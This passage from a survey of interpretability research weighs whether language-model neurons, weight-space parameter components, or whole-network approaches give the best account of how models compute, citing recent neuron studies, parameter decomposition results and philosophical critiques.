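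Under recursive generalization, each new response has an intelligible link to an earlier one. Under superposition, two features could instead share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere, and researchers would then learn almost nothing from the grouping.

However, a patient observer can link nearly any two things. 高 gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and ends up responding to broccoli, by way of yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields. Such a chain is weak evidence if someone makes it up afterwards, but much better evidence if researchers see each link appear in turn during training. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons grow this way, and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

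He also tried to force superposition to appear. As 高 recounts, he cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, each covered a broader but still recognisable category. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

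This counts against the idea that crowding alone produces arbitrary mixtures, but it is weaker evidence about rare features. The toy models that researchers built in 2022 to study how networks pack in features develop superposition when features are seldom active, but curves are common in photographs. A language model handles many facts that come up once in millions of words.

### What a pole is

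Cammarata's main number for language models counts poles, not neurons. In most current language models, a neuron calculates two weighted sums of the vector $x$ that it receives from the residual stream. One is the gate, $g \cdot x$, and the other is $u \cdot x$. The neuron's activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

and it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a vector that stays fixed after training. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into numbers close to zero.

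A neuron therefore has a large effect only when its gate is clearly positive, and the other sum then determines the sign. If the gate is 3, the activation is about 5.7 when the other sum is 2 and about −5.7 when it is −2. If the gate is −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either value.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The neuron adds a positive multiple of $w$ to the stream at its positive pole and a negative multiple at its negative pole, which pushes later layers the opposite way. Different inputs can drive the two poles, so researchers describe them separately.

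In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model and the definition of success changed and the tools improved. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the success rate, because a neuron with one role at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two successes, although anyone who ignored the sign would call it polysemantic. If 90% of poles are clean, and the two poles of a neuron are clean independently of each other, only about 81% of neurons are clean at both.

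Cammarata acknowledges how much the estimate depends on his choice of thresholds. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so its number of jobs depends on which activations researchers consider too weak to count. Some errors also made neurons' jobs seem less related than they were. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several unrelated jobs until closer inspection showed that it was often active just before the word "boat". The tool did not detect this pattern because it examined only the preceding text.

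*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) describes a mixed reaction to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much.

### Testing neurons in a large language model

In November, Cammarata's colleagues published firmer evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper begins with three ways neurons could have failed as units of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, their strongest activations might come from inputs too varied for any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly.

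They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each block of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert also processes every token.

For each token, the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the word that actually comes next. If the loss started at 2, for example, a 2.9% rise would mean the typical probability of the right word fell by about 6%.

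The researchers removed the weak activations all at once, so redundancy could not have hidden their importance, as it can when someone ablates components one at a time. But a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next, so the result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are useless. A few rare kinds of text could also depend on thousands of weak activations, and the damage to them would barely change the average loss.

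To find out what the strong activations do, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron, for instance, mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

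This way of describing a neuron only partly separates it from the rest of the network. The finished description may be a short phrase that doesn't mention other components, but the researchers arrived at it by studying the neuron's connections. The topic of a text alone would have been a poor guide, because texts on different subjects can activate a neuron for the same computational purpose.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model had to use it without seeing the neuron's activations. The researchers ran several tests:

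- **Detection.** The model predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The model estimated the neuron's activation at each token where it was strongly active. Substituting the estimates for the real values undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
- **Synthesis.** From the descriptions, models wrote texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

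The detection test is easy, because random text seldom resembles what a neuron detects. The description "American states" would pick out a passage about Colorado from random prose and still be wrong about the neuron. A vague description is less likely to pass the synthesis test. Simulation is the most informative of the three because it tests whether the description can replace the neuron, and for strong activations it mostly can. But simulation tests the effect of only one neuron. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons with their descriptions at once, the errors might cancel or build up from layer to layer.

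### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier work described neurons by the texts that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead asked what each neuron contributes to the model's output.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. An automatically generated description, based on when the neuron is active, did not mention the name.

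Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate a neuron's output vector into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change to each number in an earlier state of the model changes each number in a later one. Averaging these tables over many positions in many texts gives one linear map for each layer, which researchers can use to estimate the words that a vector tends to promote. The average can describe a particular case poorly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the average, and that a version that mostly discards such positions is better at recovering the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

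Shone and Dunlap used this tool to revisit three objections to studying neurons, including the objection that neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still be active in many unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron is. The finding also doesn't settle whether "John" is one concept or only a word shared by several people.

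Another objection was that layers represent the same concept differently, which would make it impossible to compare neurons in different layers. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The residual stream's design makes this plausible but does not guarantee it, since later layers could have learned to use the same direction differently.

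They also examined the objection that facts are spread over many neurons, and found it correct. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons that can each be interpreted.

This result shows that neurons can be separable in one sense but not in others. Researchers can describe each neuron by itself, but they cannot attribute the fact to any one of them, because the model often still gets it right when that neuron is missing. Editing the fact means changing many neurons, and each may also contribute to other facts. Neurons can still be useful in practice. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text and steer models.

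### Do larger models get cleaner?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through every MLP neuron, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

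In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
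| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Whether this makes larger models cleaner depends on the purpose. The falling share suggests that each neuron is becoming more selective and so should be easier to describe, but the rising number makes a full account of any one prediction longer. Nobody can take in 286,000 contributions to one token, however clear each one is, and software that summarised them would have to correctly identify which ones matter together.

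The study also found that the original figure of 7.8% of neurons kept made the model look sparser than it was. That figure covered 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left out the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had not pruned. Counting the shared expert raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12%. Both shares are still lower than the share in the largest Gemma 3 model, so the finding of sparsity holds in a weaker form.

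A subtler problem is that a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens the router sends there. If those tokens are already similar, the neuron can look selective because of the sorting. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a general clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect there may be smaller. It also did not test whether people or models can describe the neurons accurately, so its results are evidence about sparsity and do not change the 90% estimate.

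### The choice of text

The texts that researchers use can make a neuron look more specialized than it is. A neuron that responds to both recipes and legal contracts will seem to respond only to recipes if the collection has no contracts. Shone and Dunlap cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, presses this point against the Goodfire studies. People want to understand networks partly so that they can anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested. An explanation that works on ordinary text may be little use for that, and ought at least to tell researchers more than they would learn from reading the prompt. The essay suggests trying gibberish, malicious requests, strings that are known to make models behave oddly, and invented patterns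 that a model can learn only from the prompt itself.

The objection comes without experiments, so it identifies a gap but doesn't demonstrate a failure. It matters most for weak activations. Ignoring them makes little difference on average, but on an unusual prompt many of them might add up, or a rare mode might become the main one. The record-breaking texts that Tigges and colleagues generated go some way beyond ordinary data, but the agents wrote them to fit existing descriptions, which is a poor way to discover functions that those descriptions omit.

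### From readable neurons to a readable network

If further work confirms the 90% estimate on all kinds of text, researchers could describe a large set of parts separately, without training a second network or worrying about whether it computes things the same way as the original. That would answer one of the main objections to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, and it would undermine the claim that a neuron has no role that can be described apart from the whole network.

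A catalogue of neurons would not amount to understanding the network, because neurons in this debate belong to the MLPs, and the catalogue would leave out how the attention heads move information between tokens. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata concedes that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

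Clean neurons are also compatible with superposition elsewhere in the same network. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference. On this view, a neuron could have one clear function even if unrelated components slightly alter the input it receives from the residual stream.

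Combinations are harder to deal with than crowding, because even correct descriptions of the parts may not explain what they do together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrated this with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. He found two vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. He also found a single vector that steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. A neuron also adds a fixed vector at varying strengths, and later layers receive the sum of thousands of such additions. However, Hewitt optimised his vectors to produce these effects, so his experiments show that a model can respond this way, but they do not show that its own neurons make it do so.

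## The case for dividing the weights under constraints set by the whole

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its activations. Hewitt's steering vectors raised the problem that parts can behave unexpectedly together, and parameter decomposition addresses it by testing parts in combination. Researchers accept a division only if it meets two conditions on the whole network. The parts must add up to the complete set of weights, and on any input, the network must give nearly the same output with every combination of parts that includes the parts needed for that input.

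Supporters of this middle position look for parts that people can study one at a time, but they count something as a part only once it has been fitted to the rest of the network.

Proponents have two reasons for dividing the weights. The first, which *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) mentions, is that training stores whatever a network learns in its weights, so they are a natural place to look. The second is that any combination of weight parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights, so, unlike a transcoder, it cannot perform a computation that is impossible for that architecture.

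Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve neurons spread over several layers, but the weights that store it form a single direction in parameter space, which has one dimension for every weight. Changing the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, while removing that direction from the weights would have no effect on any other input.

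### One matrix, two good divisions

A small matrix shows what the conditions demand. It splits into two parts, $A$ and $B$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}}_{A}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

The matrix also splits by columns, into a part $C$ that keeps the left column (3, 1) and a part $D$ that keeps the right column (1, 3). Both parts have zeros elsewhere. The table gives the output of the whole matrix and of each part on four inputs.

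| Input | Whole matrix | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) | (3, 1) | (−1, −3) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |

If the data consist of (1, 1) and (1, −1), splitting the matrix into $A$ and $B$ is better, because each input needs only one part. If the data consist of (1, 0) and (0, 1), splitting it by columns is better for the same reason. The matrix alone favours neither split, so the right division depends on the data. If the inputs point in all directions, nearly every input needs both parts under any split, and there is little reason to divide the matrix.

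Keeping all four parts and using whichever suits the input would break the sum condition, because $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ add up to twice the matrix. Halving them fixes the sum, but then the input (1, 1) needs three of the four halves to reach (4, 4). The sum condition therefore discourages splitting broad features into ever narrower ones. A transcoder has no such constraint and could learn a separate feature for each of the four inputs.

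In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with one of the method's developers, the host asks how the method would divide a car into parts. A steering wheel and a speedometer both work whenever the car is running, so the method might merge them into one part. Sharkey agrees that separating two mechanisms requires inputs on which one is active and the other is not. The answer also depends on which function of the car one wants to explain. If that function is getting a person from A to B, the speedometer may not matter.

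### How the method works

In the version Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, each part was a vector with as many entries as the network had weights. For each input, they used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept the top few, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. They also penalised parts for using many layers or having high rank, which means acting on many independent directions. The method took a lot of memory, and they had to decide beforehand how many parts an input should need.

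Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the fixed number with a learned estimate and the gradients with random ablations. One of their test networks calculates 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The earlier version had divided the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs into about 100 parts, one per function. With the newer one, they found that the matrix acts as a single part of rank 50, which every input uses. They think the earlier answer was an error caused by a badly chosen number of parts.

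Both versions worked only on toy networks, for the most part. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model. They start by writing each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each term $u_cv_c^\top$ is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. It adds $u_c$ to the output in proportion to how far the incoming vector points along $v_c$. A weight matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small.

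A second network then predicts the *causal importance* $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token. A value of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there without affecting the model's output, and a value of 1 means that it must stay intact. To test these predictions, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.95 can therefore lose at most 5% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can lose any amount. The model has to produce nearly the same output whatever the values of $r_c$. In the matrix example, $B$ has an importance of 0 on the input (1, 1), because the output is (4, 4) with all of $B$, half of it or none. On (1, 0), halving $B$ changes the output from (3, 1) to (2.5, 1.5), so $B$ has to stay.

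Testing every combination is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose someone adds a spurious part $E$, with 5 in every position, and another part $-E$ that cancels it. The parts still add up to the original weights, and removing both $E$ and $-E$ doesn't change the output. But removing only $-E$ changes the output on (1, 1) from (4, 4) to (14, 14), so neither can count as unimportant.

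The stricter test also rules out a kind of cheating that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. One could invent a separate part for each training example, give it whatever weights produce the right output, and add one more part to correct the sum. With only that example's part switched on, this would reproduce every output in the training data without explaining how the network works, but it fails once some of the other parts stay on.

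There are too many combinations to try them all, and random ones rarely include the worst. The 2026 method therefore adds an adversary, a search procedure that repeatedly adjusts the values of $r_c$ to change the model's output as much as possible. Training then adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted importances to reduce that change.

An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict a test of a decomposition. If a network has many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones each add a little interference, which mostly cancels out. The adversary could remove only the negative contributions, and the positive ones would add up. The researchers therefore make it use the same ablation on a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, so that it has to rely on systematic faults.

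Other terms in the training objective keep the description short. One penalises the use of many subcomponents by summing $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and tokens, where $p$ is a positive number. Another gives an extra penalty to subcomponents that matter often. Without it, some had two unrelated functions, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

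Parameter decomposition partly overlaps with activation-based methods. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) rewrites a transcoder as a form of parameter decomposition, with its input and output directions as $v_c$ and $u_c$, and counts a part as important whenever its feature is active.

### What it found in a language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed for 38,912 subcomponents in its 24 attention and MLP matrices, and about 10,000 remained in use. Processing a token requires 205 of these on average, or about 2%. When the researchers varied the number allowed from half to four times 38,912, the number in use hardly changed, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

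Some combinations of the parts reproduce the model better than others. The table compares the results with the model's own loss during training. For example, a loss of 2.84 is what the model had reached after 27% of its training computation.

| What stays switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
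| Important ones, with the rest randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above 0 raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. That is respectable for a division of nearly the whole model. By the same measure, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced the activations of just one layer of GPT-4, though such different models are hard to compare.

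The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching, the adversary produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 if they are identical. It rose to 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore changes the model's predictions drastically, so the decomposition does not meet its own central condition. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest that the decomposition has to be robust to the ablations people are likely to make in practice, which is sensible but much weaker than requiring robustness to every combination.

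A less obvious drawback is the size of the network that predicts causal importance. It is itself a transformer, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This doesn't make its predictions wrong, since researchers can check them by ablation. But each part is simple partly because another large network does the complicated work of predicting when that part matters.

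### A part that needs a partner

The query matrix in the second layer helps determine which earlier tokens an attention head attends to. One of its subcomponents is strongly active on nearly all linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it usually has causal importance only if the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". The model can usually do without it in "she is".

The explanation is that a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, each with a query subcomponent at the current token and a key subcomponent at an earlier one. The linking-verb subcomponent pairs strongly with two key subcomponents, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there". When neither is active, the linking-verb subcomponent has little effect on the score. A researcher can therefore describe when it is active without mentioning the rest of the network, but needs to include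 its partners to say how much it matters.

These pairs also span architectural units such as attention heads. Another query subcomponent makes the model attend to recent tokens, and ablating it greatly reduces this attention in every head in the layer that showed it. Someone who studied each head separately would see several similar behaviours rather than the one mechanism in the weights that the heads share.

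The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the strict test matters. After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest subcomponents that would preserve this prediction and found six. Some carry the fact that a princess is female from one token to the next, and the others detect the verb and promote a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

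These six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" only when the subcomponents that compete with them are off. In the real model, many other parts raise the probability of different words, and something has to suppress them. If the adversary may choose which of the other subcomponents to leave on, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. Under the adversarial test, the search kept 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much of the published work that finds small circuits by ablation has the same fault, since few studies use an adversary.

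They also edited one subcomponent, which is active on the opening character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its output direction so that the model would complete the emoticons with "o", a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better on both counts. The researchers say they chose an easy case.

### An algorithm spread across every matrix

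Each subcomponent in these examples belongs to a single matrix. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) argues that single matrices are the wrong place to look for at least some algorithms. Xu trained small transformers to take two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and simultaneously give the remainders of $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$ after division by 97. For a long time the networks only memorised their training examples, but then they abruptly learned to solve new ones.

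Xu then tried to rebuild the trained networks from simplified versions of the changes that training had made to their weights:

- **Each matrix separately.** Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. With the 64 largest pieces of every matrix in the shared part of the network, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%.
- **All matrices together.** Xu laid each matrix out as a row of one large table and simplified the table. With half of its pieces, accuracy was between 1% and 11%, where guessing would give about 1%.
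- **Directions of training.** Xu saved the weights at many points during training and found the directions in which the complete list of weights had moved most. Five such directions were enough for accuracies of 93% to 99%.

Each of these five directions involves every matrix at once. Xu concludes that the algorithm lies in how the matrices work together, that it can be seen only in the training history, and that breaking up the matrices one at a time may miss it.

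The failure of single matrices is less damaging to parameter decomposition than it looks, because Xu's test discards the smaller pieces for all inputs, whereas parameter decomposition keeps every piece and tries to identify which ones each input needs. In the example above, $A$ and $B$ are exactly the pieces that singular value decomposition gives, and $A$ accounts for 80% of the matrix's total squared size. Keeping only $A$ would give (0, 0) on the input (1, −1), where the right answer is (2, −2). A small piece can therefore be essential for some inputs. Similarly, the networks Xu tested often stayed near chance with 88% of the squared size retained.

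The joint test is also narrow. It looks for patterns that the matrices share, but matrices can work closely together without resembling each other. Its failure doesn't show that every method using only the finished weights would fail.

Another of Xu's experiments suggests that suitable parts exist. For each task, Xu found the ten directions in weight space that most affected it and removed them from the full weight vector. Removing the directions for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other tasks by at most 1 point. Xu presents this as evidence that the tasks are separable in the network's activations, but the procedure changes the weights, and its directions can span many matrices. Each task also had its own output layer, which probably accounts for some of the separation. In the interior of the shared part of the network, the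 other tasks suffered about 6% to 21% as much damage as the target task, judging by Xu's selectivity scores. Removing the directions eliminated only a fraction of each ability, so they are not complete mechanisms.

In principle, components that span several matrices answer Xu's objection. A parameter component is a direction in the space of all the weights, so it can include coordinated changes to every matrix, as the sky-is-blue example requires. Some evidence suggests that the method can find them. In toy networks that spread each function over two or three layers, the 2025 stochastic version found matching subcomponents in every layer involved. But the researchers knew the right grouping in advance, and the results varied with the random starting point.

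Nobody has shown this in practice for a network whose algorithm is unknown. The current method trains subcomponents within single matrices, then groups them by how often they matter at the same token. This grouping misses subcomponents that work together across different tokens, such as the linking-verb query and its keys. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the grouping in their analysis of the language model, because they found the subcomponents interpretable enough without it. Sharkey told AXRP that even the original version, whose parts could span the whole network, was biased towards parts that stay within one layer.

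Xu's networks would make a good test. They calculate all three answers for every pair of numbers, so the mechanisms for addition and multiplication are always in use together, and parameter decomposition would probably merge them. To avoid this, researchers would need to measure one answer at a time and check whether each answer depends on only some of the components. If every answer still depended on all of them, the shared part of the network would be a single indivisible component by this method's criteria.

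## The case for starting from the whole network

Some researchers expect large networks to turn out like that, with so much mutual dependence that looking for parts is the wrong way to begin. They would start from the behaviour of the whole network, or from the activity of many neurons at once, and go into finer detail only where they have to, an approach called top-down interpretability. One of its philosophical forerunners is decades older than today's language models and concerns a network with four hidden neurons.

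### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked whether a neural network can hold beliefs in the everyday sense. People ordinarily treat a belief as something a person can gain or lose without gaining or losing others, and that causes some actions but not others. Their example is Inspector Clouseau, who hears a butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether the first belief, the second or both did.

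They then trained a network to judge sixteen short sentences as true or false. It had 16 input units, 4 hidden units, 1 output unit and 73 adjustable numbers. The first eight inputs encoded an animal and the last eight a feature. The table gives each feature's code and the right answers. The sentences marked with an asterisk were not in the training data, but the network got them right. Only a second network, B, learned the sentence about eggs.

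| Feature | Code | Inputs on | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | true | – |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | true* | false |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | true | false |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | false* | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | – | false | true |
| eggs (B only) | 11001000 | 3 | – | – | true |

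The network stores the information that dogs have fur, in the sense that it gives the right answer. But every answer uses many weights and hidden units, and every weight helps with many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence helped cause a particular answer. Network B also supported this conclusion, because its weights differed from the first network's in many places and nobody could identify the difference that represented fish having eggs.

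The comparison with Network B is weaker than it looks, because networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually differ widely too. A better test would have been to train the first network further on the new sentence and record which weights changed.

The codes in the table also allow a simpler account. A sentence about dogs or cats is true if at least four of the feature inputs are on, and a sentence about fish is true if fewer than four are on. This rule covers all the training sentences, both new sentences, and the sentence about eggs. A network could implement it with two hidden units, one active for fish when fewer than four feature inputs are on, and the other active for dogs and cats when at least four are on. Neither unit would stand for "dogs have fur", but it would be easy to describe what each one does. We can't tell from the right answers alone whether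 the 1990 networks learned this rule or something messier. Still, a network that doesn't divide into beliefs can divide neatly into other parts.

Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if human memory works like these networks, then beliefs as common sense understands them do not exist. They limited this argument to networks whose hidden units have no straightforward meaning. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls it the most widely debated argument of its kind.

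One reply was that the network might store each sentence separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the rest intact. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that discovering such a scheme would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely.

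Others suggested that a belief is a pattern of values in the hidden units, such as the 21, 75, 73 and 12 that appear when the network receives "Dogs have fur". But these patterns are temporary, and people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Critics then proposed that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the dispositions for different sentences are inseparable, so nobody can say that one contributed to an answer while another did not. Other philosophers later built a network in which, they argued, distributed representations did act separately. Ramsey replied that the features that acted separately were not truly distributed.

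Interpretability researchers have since found some of what the critics hoped for. In the Dallas experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they could tell which routes the model used to reach its answer, which is much like learning which belief Clouseau relied on. Parameter components come closer still, because they last as long as the weights do and matter on some inputs but not others. But they aren't beliefs, since Bushnaq and colleagues needed several of them to account for a single pronoun.

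### Emergence, compression and exceptions

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott base their argument mainly on the size of AI models. They describe these models as complex systems, with huge numbers of components and weak, nonlinear connections between them. Such systems have emergent properties, which appear only once enough components interact. Meteorologists do not trace every molecule of air, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. People often cannot explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space and not the one beside it.

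Their second argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If that much compression were possible, Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who argued similarly in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

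However, a large model can have a short explanation. "It works out the state and then looks up the capital" is a useful account of what Haiku does with Dallas, but the model still needs room to store fifty capitals. Much of a model's size may come from facts and exceptions that a good explanation can mention without listing. People also don't need to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Engineers maintain operating systems with millions of lines of code by consulting the part they need.

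Hendrycks and Hiscott have a stronger case about exceptions. Much of a model's complexity handles inputs that no simple rule covers, and they think the risks often lie in those inputs. A summary that works on typical text may leave them out. The adversarial tests of parameter decomposition showed a similar gap between typical and worst cases.

But a summary of the whole network also leaves out exceptions, and usually more of them. So the argument favours starting from the whole network only if regularities at that level are more reliable than those at lower levels. This may well be true of gases, where the behaviour of individual molecules averages out. It is less obvious for a language model, where a single word in the prompt can reverse the answer.

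### Prediction and composition

Peter Park, who has worked on complex systems in biology and social science, gives a different reason for pessimism in *The limited upside of interpretability*. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state, so the only way to find out what it will do is to let it run. An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between, so the solar system is not irreducible in this sense. Ecosystems are often irreducible, and Park quotes a paper by the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who attribute this to the complexity of ecological communities, the difficulty of listing in advance which conditions will matter, and the new kinds of state that can arise along the way.

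Park expects the same factors to apply to advanced AI systems acting in complicated environments. If researchers know the environment exactly, the most efficient way to predict the system is to run it there. Otherwise, they have to rely on coarse models, whose predictions can be robust but are limited in scope. An ecologist may be able to predict the rough mix of trees in a forest, but not which species will fill a particular gap. Park therefore has more faith in simple precautions, such as limiting what an AI system can do, than in studying its circuits.

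Readers of the essay raised several objections:

- Detailed knowledge can support coarse predictions. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next move without running it, but someone who knew how it searches and what it values could predict that it would win.
- The argument seems to prove too much, because people are at least as complex as AI models, and others predict them quite well from their goals and habits. Park accepted this, and said the difficulty was in finding a person's intentions by examining the brain.
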